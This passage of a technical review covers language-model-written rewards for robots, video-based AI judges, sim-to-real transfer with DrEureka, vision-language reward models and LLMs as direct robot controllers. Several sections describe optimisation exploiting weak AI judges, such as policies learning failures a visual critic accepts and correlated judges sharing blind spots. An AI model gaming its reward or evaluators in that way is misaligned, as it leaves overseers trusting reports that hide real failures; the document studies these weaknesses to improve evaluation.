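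ROOT's ratings average 4.14 over all seven tasks. The next best system, Language to Rewards, averages 3.56, but its accuracy was only 10% on the trot and 14% on the pace. Sadikoglu and colleagues point out a similar mismatch for LAPP and conclude that the ratings alone cannot establish correct coordination.

The accuracy formula may account for part of the mismatch. For the trot and the pace, it multiplies scores for survival, speed, coordination and smoothness. A robot that moves its legs in the right order but much too slowly would score near zero, and a judge looking at its legs could reasonably give it a 4. For the crab-crawl, the instruction asks for a low, stable body, but the accuracy measure mainly checks the direction of travel and which feet touch the ground together. A policy can score well with the wrong posture, so Text2Reward's lead on this task may reflect how little the measure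 checks posture.

In an ablation on the canter and the two Ant tasks, removing access to past experiments cut average accuracy from 51% to 11%, and removing the video descriptions as well cut it to 2%. The researchers did not remove the video descriptions alone, so the experiment does not show how much video review adds to the complete system.

### Whether the judges share the searcher's blind spots

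In both systems, one model reviews videos during the search and other models rate videos at the end. If all of them overlook the same faults, the final ratings will rise whether or not the behaviour improves. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the judge to avoid favouring GPT-5's output, but both models come from OpenAI. ROOT's judges are Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V, and only Gemma comes from the same developer, Google, as the Gemini model that reviewed videos during the search.

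Research on text gives some reason for concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more mistakes, as do accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much a second judge helps. Suppose two judges wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The probability that both accept it is

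$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of judge $i$'s errors, counting an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0.

Their tests on written claims used readings of the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed the rate of shared errors. With one method of reading the activations, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

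The formula shows why. If each judge passes 30% of faulty videos, both pass a given faulty video 16.6% of the time when their correlation is 0.36, and 14.5% of the time when it is 0.26. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both judges so that each passes only 20% lowers the figure to 9.8%, a larger drop than the lower correlation gives.

A search makes the problem worse because it keeps the policies that its own reviewer approves, so that reviewer has already wrongly approved any faulty policy that survives. In the example with a correlation of 0.36, the second judge would pass 55% of these surviving faulty policies, compared with 30% of faulty videos in general.

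*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge from video whether a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5, and Gemma 4 31B, one of ROOT's judges, reached 0.75. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on physical contact. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success.

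*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which had models classify the outcomes of robot attempts, also found errors about contact. Gemini 3.1 reported contact more than half the time when the gripper had touched nothing. Both sets of tests used robot arms and asked about outcomes, so they provide little evidence of how well models judge the style of a gait. But "keep both hands on the package" and "move diagonal legs together" are instructions about contact, which several models judge poorly. ROOT's judges receive three camera views and the simulator's record of falls, which should prevent some of the cruder mistakes.

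As a policy improves, faults that are hard to see may also make up a larger share of those that remain. In a controlled tray task in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), training reduced the number of times that a visual judge accepted an object hovering above the tray as placed. But the judge accepted a larger share of the remaining hovers, because most were below the tray's rim, where the camera gave weaker evidence. The same weakness matters when a visual model supplies the reward directly. In a drawer task in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), training raised correct openings by 10.2 percentage points and openings of the wrong drawer by 10.9.

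Human raters, whose judgments do not share these particular weaknesses, compared ROOT with other systems. They watched pairs of videos, one from ROOT and one from another system, and chose the one that better matched the description. They preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. The tasks were the canter and the two Ant gaits, including both cases in which another system had clearly higher accuracy. This supports the view that the accuracy measure misses something people care about.

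The preference is modest, however, and the way it was counted makes it look larger. The percentages leave out ties, so if 40 of 100 comparisons favour ROOT, 30 go against it and 30 are ties, the result is 57%. They also pool all the other systems, including some that failed almost completely, such as Eureka and CARD, which had accuracies below 2% on the crab-crawl. A majority against this pool does not mean that people preferred ROOT to Text2Reward, its strongest rival on that task. For Reward Design Agent, the alignment figures come entirely from GPT-4.1's judgments. Asking it about each video four times evens out random variation in its answers but would not correct any consistent mistake.

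### Working out what the person meant

Part of the disagreement between success and alignment comes from the instructions. The humanoid benchmark has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them from the official task definitions. Their instruction for moving the package requires the robot to keep contact with it, but the benchmark's own test doesn't check for contact. Someone moving a bag of sand might not mind if the robot threw it. A system can only take into account whether throwing is acceptable if the person mentions it or the model guesses it.

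Both systems fill in such details before and during the search. ROOT first expands the instruction into a longer specification that names relevant physical signals and likely failures. The video reviewer then checks the robot's behavior against this specification, so if the expansion misreads the instruction, the reviewer will judge the robot against the misreading. The final judges and the human raters work from the task description, so they could notice the error. In the package example, the requirement for both palms appeared only after a robot had pushed with its torso. Similarly, designers who revise a reward by hand often discover a missing requirement when they see a robot fail to meet it.

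Sadikoglu and colleagues define the behavioural gap of a reward $r$ for a task $T$ as

$$\Delta_H(r;T) = \mathbb{E}\big[d_H(\tau, T)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is an attempt by the trained policy and $d_H$ is how far a person would judge it to be from what they wanted. Nobody can write $d_H$ down, so the search has to rely on a model's description of the video in its place.

A person can at least rank examples. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the measure proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compares a person's ranking with the reward's ranking using a standard statistic, Kendall's tau-b:

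$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_r)}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. $T_h$ and $T_r$ count the pairs tied only in the person's ranking and only in the reward's, respectively. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

Suppose a person ranks four attempts at the package task from best to worst: pushing with both hands, shoving with the torso, throwing, and leaving the package alone. A reward for fast delivery might rank throwing first, then shoving, then pushing, with no delivery last. The two rankings agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so the coefficient is 0. The benchmark's success test ranks the three deliveries equally, above leaving the package alone. It agrees with the person on three pairs and ties the other three, which gives a coefficient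 of 0.71. This is fairly high even though the test cannot distinguish pushing from throwing, so the tied pairs need to be checked separately.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested whether the measure helps people tune rewards by hand. Participants worked on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. With the coefficient, their rewards led to more successful landings and they rated the mental effort 30% lower, but they still revised their rewards about 40 times.

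## Getting the reward onto a physical robot

Reward code written for a simulator can't run unchanged on a real robot, because it reads exact values that the robot can only estimate from its sensors. The simulator's physics is also never completely accurate. Real floors may be more slippery than simulated ones, and real motors may be weaker.

Researchers get around this in two ways. One is to leave the reward in the simulator. A trained policy no longer needs its reward, so engineers can train it in simulation and copy only the policy to the robot. The other is to have a vision-language model compute a reward from camera images, so that the robot can learn from its attempts in the real world. (Language to Rewards did neither, since its controller planned in a simulated copy of the real scene.)

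### Randomising the physics

Domain randomisation is a common way to prepare a policy for physics that the simulator gets wrong. Each simulated attempt uses random values, drawn from set ranges, for quantities such as friction, weight and motor strength. A policy that works across all of these values is more likely to work with the real ones, which nobody knows exactly. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real values, while ranges that are too wide train the policy for conditions that never occur, so it may learn badly or use too much force.

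Engineers usually choose these ranges by hand. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka by having GPT-4 choose them as well as write the reward. The new problem is

$$\max_{R,\,\mathcal{T}} \; F_{M^*}\big(A(M,\mathcal{T},R)\big)$$

The learning algorithm $A$ trains a policy in the simulator $M$, with the reward $R$ and with physics drawn from the ranges $\mathcal{T}$. But the task score $F$ now counts only in the real world, $M^*$, where the search cannot measure it. DrEureka therefore works in three steps:

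1. GPT-4 searches for a reward as in Eureka, but the prompt also contains a safety instruction.
2. A program tests the resulting policy in simulation, changing one physical quantity at a time, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 receives these limits and picks a range for each quantity it wants to vary. It does this 16 times, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy on each set of ranges.

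The table shows part of one set for a four-legged robot.

| Quantity | Values tested | Policy still succeeded | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Bounciness | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

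GPT-4 wrote in its comments that the friction range covers surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. It cut the range for bounciness because bouncing has little to do with running.

### What the safety instruction changed

Without the safety instruction, the prompt asked only for a robot that runs forward at exactly 2 metres per second. GPT-4 wrote a reward with terms for speed, smooth actions and slow rotation, but none for posture. In simulation, the trained robot reached 1.83 metres per second by dragging its hip and three of its feet along the ground, but the real robot fell face-first at the starting line.

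The safety instruction asked for steady movement, a level torso about 0.34 metres high, and legs that move smoothly within their joint limits. GPT-4 then wrote

$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|}\cdot e^{-5g}\cdot L\cdot e^{-0.1\Delta}$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $h$ is the torso height, $g$ measures how far the torso is from level, and $\Delta$ is the change in the robot's action since the last step. $L$ is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, speed cannot make up for bad posture. A robot running at the right speed with its torso 10 centimetres too low earns at most 61% of the full reward, and one that tilts by 30 degrees earns at most about 8%. The policy trained on this reward was slower in simulation, at 1.70 metres per second, but it walked at 1.21 on the real robot even without randomised physics.

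The safety instruction contains a good deal of human expertise, such as the right torso height, although Ma and colleagues describe the method as working without human supervision. In a later task, the prompt also included a suggested weight for any term based on motor torque.

### The legged robot, the hand and the ball

The main test used a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, on a five-metre track. The researchers compared DrEureka's reward and ranges with those that other roboticists had designed for the same robot. They also kept DrEureka's reward and changed only the ranges.

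| Reward | Ranges for the physics | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | Everything the first policy tolerated | 1.43 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within those limits | 0.98 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, without seeing the limits | 0.09 |
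| DrEureka | GPT-4, with the limits | 1.66 on average, 1.83 at best |

With the human-designed ranges, the two rewards did about equally well (1.32 and 1.35), so most of DrEureka's advantage on this robot seems to come from the ranges. GPT-4 needed the measured limits to choose good ranges. Without the limits, 15 of its 16 policies were dangerously jerky, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection.

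The human design was at a slight disadvantage because its policy had to learn a range of speeds and the test used only one. The best DrEureka policy also matched or beat the human-designed one on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet.

In the second test, a robot hand with 16 joints had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The policy received only the hand's current and past joint angles, with no information about where the cube was. The human-designed version turned the cube 3.24 radians, about half a turn. DrEureka's best policy turned it 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, or 2.9 times as far. (The paper's introduction gives the improvement as nearly 300%, but it is about 190%.) DrEureka's average was 4.67 radians, and its policies sometimes dropped the cube, which the human-designed one never did. The researchers could not tell from simulation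 which of the 16 policies would do best in reality, so they had to try them all on the hardware. A user who could test only one should expect a result nearer the average.

Ma and colleagues had the Go1 balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task with no existing human design for comparison. The simulator can model only a rigid ball, so the prompt warned GPT-4 that the real one was hollow, bouncy and soft. In the laboratory, with a person holding a horizontal leash, the robot stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average. It lasted only 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the randomised physics included pushes. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for more than four minutes and recovered when someone kicked the ball. The test shows that randomisation can make up for a known flaw in the simulator.

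### Rotating objects by touch

A hand that turns an object with its fingertips needs to feel when the object begins to slip. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a four-fingered hand with touch sensors to rotate objects about three axes. The palm faced up or down, and the fingers held the object away from it. The simulator had more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples, and Eureka's original prompt produced no working rewards.

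The researchers changed the prompt to list every variable with its type, which reduced coding errors. They also let the language model set the size of the bonus for reaching a target angle and of the penalty for failing. Eureka had added a fixed bonus to the model's reward function, which can be far too large or too small relative to the other reward terms. The solve rate below is the share of episodes with a success score above 1.

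| Language model | Solve rate, both changes | Solve rate, adjustable bonus and penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 28% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 10% |

When the prompt listed the variables but left out the adjustable bonus and penalty, every model had a solve rate of 0%. Most models had a low solve rate even with the best prompt, but their best reward functions performed about equally well, producing 5.1 to 5.5 full rotations per 30-second episode. The table covers 1,000 of the 2,000 reward functions in the experiment.

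Field and colleagues then moved the behaviour to the real hand in two stages. They first used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" policy that received the object's exact position and speed from the simulator. A "student" policy, which received only joint and touch readings, then learned to copy the teacher's actions. Only the student ran on the real hand, where it handled ten household objects. They compared the results with those from a hand-tuned reward that some of the same researchers had used in earlier work.

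| Reward written by | Teacher in simulation: rotations / seconds held | Student on the real hand: rotations / seconds held |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.92 / 27.2 | 0.99 / 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 / 24.4 | 1.18 / 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 / 24.1 | 1.28 / 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 / 22.9 | 1.37 / 25.1 |

Policies trained with each reward lost most of their rotations when moved from simulation to the real hand, partly because the student policy had poorer information and partly because the real world differs from the simulation. The human reward gave the steadiest grip in simulation and the least steady one in reality, while DeepSeek-R1's did the opposite. Field and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the faster policies had become sensitive to small changes in contact, which hurt them in simulation, where contact is abrupt, but helped them catch slips with real sensors.

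DeepSeek-R1's overall lead of 38% over the human reward comes almost entirely from two of the six combinations of axis and palm direction. In the other four, it was ahead twice and behind twice. The best generated rewards were also much shorter, with 5 to 12 variables in 24 to 43 lines of code, compared with 66 variables in 111 lines for the human reward.

### Computing a reward from camera images

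If the robot is to learn in the real world, something has to judge its attempts there. A vision-language model can do this in several ways. The simplest is a similarity score. One network turns the camera image $I$ into a list of numbers $f(I)$, another turns the sentence $\ell$ into a list $g(\ell)$ of the same length, and the reward measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

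$$R(I,\ell) = \frac{f(I)\cdot g(\ell)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(\ell)\rVert}$$

Scoring how well an image matches the task description takes little computing, but an image of a closed drawer already matches the words "open the drawer" fairly well, so the score may change little as the drawer opens. For a progress estimate, the model rates how far along the task is, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. A success label is a yes or no. A model can also compare two images and pick the one closer to the goal.

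These methods give the model the task sentence with every image instead of producing a written specification. Nobody has to decide that "open" means 15 centimetres, but there is also no written definition to check.

### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) first tested which kind of judgement makes the best reward. In three simulated tasks, they trained vision-language models to predict either success or progress from a video of the whole attempt. Policies learned almost as fast from predicted progress as from the simulator's true success signal, and much more slowly from predicted success. Five levels of progress worked as well as a continuous scale. More accurate reward models also led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

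They then built a reward model for real robots. Most public recordings of robots show successes, which can't teach a model to recognise failure. The researchers created failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as a failure to "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short so that the task was only partly done. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 levels.

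Their benchmark has 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, with progress scores that people checked. Some of the results for 22 models were:

| Model | Average error, in levels from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.49 |

The general-purpose models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. Errors also varied widely between robots and scenes, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.40 on one set of recordings and 1.49 on another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.39 on a pair of robot arms handling a towel.

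In the physical test, a robot arm started with a policy trained on recordings, then practised with one reward at the end of each attempt. The reward came from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Pull the drawer out |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
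| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward recovered most of the benefit of a human judge on the drawer and about two-thirds of it on the monkey. With only 20 trials, the difference between 80% and 90% could easily be chance. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts per task. A person can manage that for one task, but automating the judging becomes important when a robot has to learn many.

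### Large Reward Models

RoboReward evaluates an attempt only after it ends. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to evaluate single moments, so that a policy can receive rewards during the attempt. They made separate models for progress, completion and comparison, all from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 8B. The progress labels were based on elapsed time, so a frame 40% of the way through a successful recording is labelled 0.4, whatever the robot is doing.

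The progress model looks poor when judged against these labels. Its average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.38 before the special training. A model that always answered 0.5 would have an error of only 0.27 if the test frames are spread evenly over the scale, as the training frames are. But a constant answer would be useless as a reward, and average error doesn't measure what matters most in a reward, which is ranking better moments above worse ones. On simulated attempts, the progress model ordered pairs of moments correctly 80% to 93% of the time. The completion model barely improved with training, from 69.2% accuracy to 69.4%.

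In simulation, practising with the progress reward raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, while practising with the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. RoboReward 8B, which its designers had trained to judge complete attempts, lowered the success rate to 53.4% when it supplied rewards during the attempt. These differences are small, and the researchers trained only one policy with each reward.

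For the tests on real robots, the researchers instead recorded 60 attempts at each task, had a model score them, and trained the policy to imitate the attempts with high scores. Each success rate again comes from 60 trials.

| Task | Before | Scored by ordinary Qwen3-VL | Scored by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
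| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The ordinary model's scores made the robot noticeably worse at the drawer task, presumably because the model gave high marks to bad attempts. The specialised model's scores improved performance on all four tasks. Wu and colleagues did not test having a person pick the attempts to imitate, so it is unclear how much better the scores could have been.

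### When scores and comparisons disagree

A model may score one robot attempt 3 and another 2, then prefer the second when comparing them directly. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to both score robot videos and compare them in pairs, and the scores and preferences conflicted in this way for about 20% of the pairs. Training a reward model on both would give it contradictory signals about which attempt is better.

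Their solution is to keep the comparisons, which agree better with human judgement, and change the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds it up to 3. The scores become 1, 3, 3 and 5. This removes every reversal from the training data, but it can leave ties where the comparison had a winner. It also makes the scores worse if the comparison was wrong rather than the scores.

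In the first column of the table, 100 means perfect scores and 0 means the largest possible error. The last column is the percentage of pairs on which a model's scores agree with its comparisons, averaged over robot attempts and answers to questions about the videos.

| Model | Scoring one attempt | Picking the better of two | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 74.1 | 58.3% | 57.3% |
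| Same base model, uncorrected labels | 73.2 | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| TrustRoboReward 4B | 76.0 | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| RoboReward 8B | 78.0 | 60.9% | 56.1% |
| TrustRoboReward 8B | 75.6 | 80.8% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.1 | 82.4% | 68.1% |

Most of the improvement in comparing attempts comes from training on comparisons, which RoboReward did not do. Correcting the scores mainly makes the model more consistent. At the larger size, RoboReward is still better at scoring a single attempt, which it was built to do. Wang and colleagues used their reward to improve computer-generated videos of robot tasks, but didn't test it on a physical robot. Human judges preferred the resulting videos to those made using RoboReward in about 69% of 68 comparisons.

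### Cost, correction and typical errors

Reward code runs so quickly that its computing time hardly matters. An image-based reward takes much longer. On one workstation graphics card, Wu and colleagues' progress model needed 0.36 seconds per query, and their comparison model, which writes a short explanation first, needed 7.1 seconds. They queried a model every ten steps over about 768,000 steps. Run one at a time, those queries would take nearly eight hours with the progress model and more than six days with the comparison model. Text2Touch trained each final teacher for 8 billion steps, and querying the progress model at the same rate would take about nine years per teacher. Image-based rewards therefore suit policies that already work to some extent and need limited practice, as in all the robot tests above. Scoring only the end of each attempt, as RoboReward does, reduces the computing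 time much further.

A person can read DrEureka's reward, see that it sets the torso height to 0.34 metres, and change the number. The correction is exact, though the policy then needs retraining. With an image-based reward, the user can rephrase the instruction or train the model on more labelled videos, but neither has a predictable effect on a particular mistake. However, an image-based reward doesn't require simulating the task, which helps with objects that are hard to simulate, such as tissues and towels.

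The typical errors differ too. A policy trained in simulation may rely on something that isn't true of the real world, as did the gait that left the robot face down at the starting line. Such failures are usually obvious, but they can damage the robot. An image-based reward typically errs by counting a failure as a success, and the robot then learns to repeat the failure. These false successes do the most harm when real ones are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. If the policy opens the drawer 10% of the time, 100 attempts produce 9 true successes and 18 false ones, so two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. At a success rate of 80%, only about 5% of them are, unless training has favoured the kinds of failure that the judge accepts.

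## Where conventional methods still do better at low-level control

In nearly every system described so far, a language model wrote the goal or the reward and a conventional method controlled the joints. The success of these systems is therefore little evidence that a language model could control the movement itself.

Conventional controllers, which compute a robot's movements, have had a clear advantage over language models that choose them, but general-purpose models have narrowed it since September 2026. This comparison is easy to confuse with one between rewards written by a language model and rewards written by an expert, where the same algorithm trains a policy on each. Results there are mixed. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on most of its 29 tasks, and in the May 2026 study of grid worlds, hand-written rewards did better on some tasks and worse on others.

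### What a low-level controller does

Robots usually have several layers of control. At the bottom, a fast loop sets the torque of each motor, often by a rule called proportional-derivative (PD) control:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle, $q^*$ is the target angle and $\dot q$ is the joint's speed. In *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set $k_p$ to 20 and $k_d$ to 0.5 for a simulated robot dog. A joint at rest 0.1 radians short of its target then gets a torque of 2, which shrinks as the joint approaches the target. The loop repeats this calculation 200 times a second.

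One layer up, a policy or a program picks the target angles. For an arm, a calculation called inverse kinematics can derive them from a desired gripper position. Most of the recent tests of "direct control" take place at this level. The language model chooses where the gripper should go next, inverse kinematics computes the joint angles, and a joint controller moves the joints to them. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes this arrangement in demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In one of them, Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with an arm that costs about $150.

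So these tests usually compare a language model with whatever policy or program would otherwise choose the gripper's path, and rarely with a joint controller.

### Control rates and model delays

Berman and colleagues reported delays of 2.5 to 5 seconds per command for models that answered immediately. When Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 reasoned at length first, each command typically took 15 to 60 seconds.

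GPT-6 Astra was slow too. The robotics company Galbot tested it in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). Thirty seconds of simulated walking took 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, so the simulator had to pause for about two and three-quarter hours in total. The table gives the number of control steps that would pass during one call if the robot did not wait.

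| Controller | Steps per second | Steps during a 2.5-second call | Steps during a 39.86-second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical walking policy from reinforcement learning | 50 | 125 | about 2,000 |
| Berman and colleagues' estimate for legged robots | 83 | about 210 | about 3,300 |
| PD loop on the simulated robot dog | 200 | 500 | about 8,000 |
| Torque loop at 1,000 steps a second | 1,000 | 2,500 | about 40,000 |

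Whether the delay is fatal depends on what the robot does in the meantime. An arm bolted to a table can hold still, which is why Berman and colleagues paused the simulator for legged robots but not for the arm. A humanoid starts to fall. Treat it as a weight balanced at a height $l$ above its feet. For a small tilt $\theta$, gravity gives

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{l}\,\theta$$

so the tilt feeds its own growth. With $l$ at 0.7 metres, a robot that starts one degree off vertical is more than 20 degrees off a second later.

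A controller can counter this by pushing back in proportion to the tilt and its speed:

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{l}\,\theta - p\,\theta - d\,\dot\theta$$

If $p$ is greater than $g/l$ and $d$ is greater than zero, every small tilt dies out. An engineer can prove this simple stability guarantee before switching the robot on. The proof assumes that the controller reacts immediately. If it reacts to measurements that are $T$ seconds old, no choice of $p$ and $d$ can stabilize the robot once $T$ exceeds $\sqrt{2l/g}$, or about 0.38 seconds for this robot. A 2.5-second model call is more than six times that limit.

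Real humanoids have many joints and can take a step to catch themselves, so the exact limit does not apply to them. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the equation describes the robot. Policies trained with reinforcement learning generally have no such proof. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the humanoid maker Figure, acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

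### Exact measurements and motor data

A PD loop reads each joint's angle from a sensor, but a language model that works from camera images has to estimate where things are, and small errors can ruin a grasp. Berman and colleagues gave their models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to look up which object was at that point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps of the whole scene made little difference.

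Feedback on the robot's own movements helps as well. In October 2026, researchers compared four general-purpose models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, removing the report of how far each movement missed its target cut success at following instructions from 90% to 80%. The average number of planning decisions rose from 17 to 36, and the average time rose from 33 minutes to 58.

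The scarcity of motor commands in text, which Yu and colleagues stressed in 2023, may now be a weaker argument for conventional methods. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. Across 21 language models, those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times what the predicted rating would give. Playground believes AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, though its public results cannot confirm this.

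### Early attempts at direct control

Wang and colleagues tested in 2023 whether GPT-4 could make a four-legged robot walk by choosing target angles for its 12 joints. The prompt described the task, the order of the joints and the control system, followed by the last 50 sensor readings and actions. Because language models handled decimals and negative numbers badly, they converted every value to a whole number between 0 and 200. GPT-4 then generated the next 12 targets ten times per simulated second. The simulator paused each time until GPT-4 had finished.

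The robot walked, and on uneven ground it recovered from a near fall. GPT-4 was the only model the researchers tried that managed this. However, the first 50 readings and actions in the prompt came from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, so GPT-4 started by continuing a walk already under way. Without sensor readings, it could not keep the robot walking. The researchers judged the gait worse than that of many learned policies, which run at 50 steps a second or more. They tested each version of the prompt in only five ten-second trials.

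In Berman and colleagues' tests of direct control, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a simulated robot dog balanced but could not make it stand up.

### GPT-6 Astra chooses the gripper's path

Within weeks of Astra's release, the Galbot Team had compared it with π0.5, a policy trained on robot data, and with a combination in which π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted or replaced them. On ten tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots, Astra alone succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts (26%) and the combination in 24 (48%). In published results, π0.5 alone succeeded about 16% of the time.

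The scores for individual tasks are more informative than the averages. They range from 0 to 100, with credit for partial progress. The second column shows the highest published score among five robot-trained policies, including π0.5.

| Task | Best robot-trained policy | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify objects | 27 | 100 | 71 |
| Classify objects by a verbal instruction | 2 | 60 | 38 |
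| Arrange digits into the largest number | 9 | 57 | 50 |
| Fold clothes | 51 | 40 | 100 |
| Build a tower | 83 | 12 | 64 |
| Put bottles in a bin | 98 | 36 | 100 |
| Make a Kong, a set of mahjong tiles | 90 | 0 | 40 |

Astra led on tasks where the hard part was working out which object should go where, but fell far behind on tasks that required coordinating two arms or handling contact precisely. Each of Astra's scores comes from only five attempts, and picking the best of five policies for each task inflates the scores in that column, but the differences are large.

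On a simpler set of tasks, mostly picking up a named object with one arm and putting it down, Astra on its own succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. Three robot-trained policies, which had no practice on these tasks, each succeeded in 17 or 18. Trials on physical arms showed the same contrast, with Astra putting a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, as 机器之心 reports.

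### The Toloka trial

In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested three ways of using Astra on a physical two-armed robot. All three used the robot's own controller, unchanged, which accepted positions or speeds for the gripper, so they relied on conventional control for the joints.

- In the "classical stack", a program found the objects in the camera image, built a three-dimensional scene and planned a path. Astra had written this program in advance.
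- In the "visuomotor" version, Astra itself looked at the images and chose the movements during the task.
- In the third version, Astra picked from a fixed list of movements on the basis of text descriptions.

The easier test had one object and one container. The harder test had three objects and two containers, and the robot had to put a named object into the correct container.

| Method | Easier test | Harder test |
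|---|---|---|
| Classical program written by Astra | 60% | 30% |
| Astra choosing movements from images | – | 90% |
| Astra choosing from a fixed list | 25% | – |

Each test had 20 scenes, so 90% means 18 successes and 30% means 6. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be about 68% to 99% for the first result and about 12% to 54% for the second. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is probably real for scenes like these.

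This result is weaker evidence against classical engineering, because a coding agent and one engineer wrote the program in a couple of evenings, where a team would once have spent several months. The program was good at identifying the right object. Most of its errors came from cases nobody had anticipated, and it failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps. An expert who spent longer refining the grasping code might have closed much of the gap.

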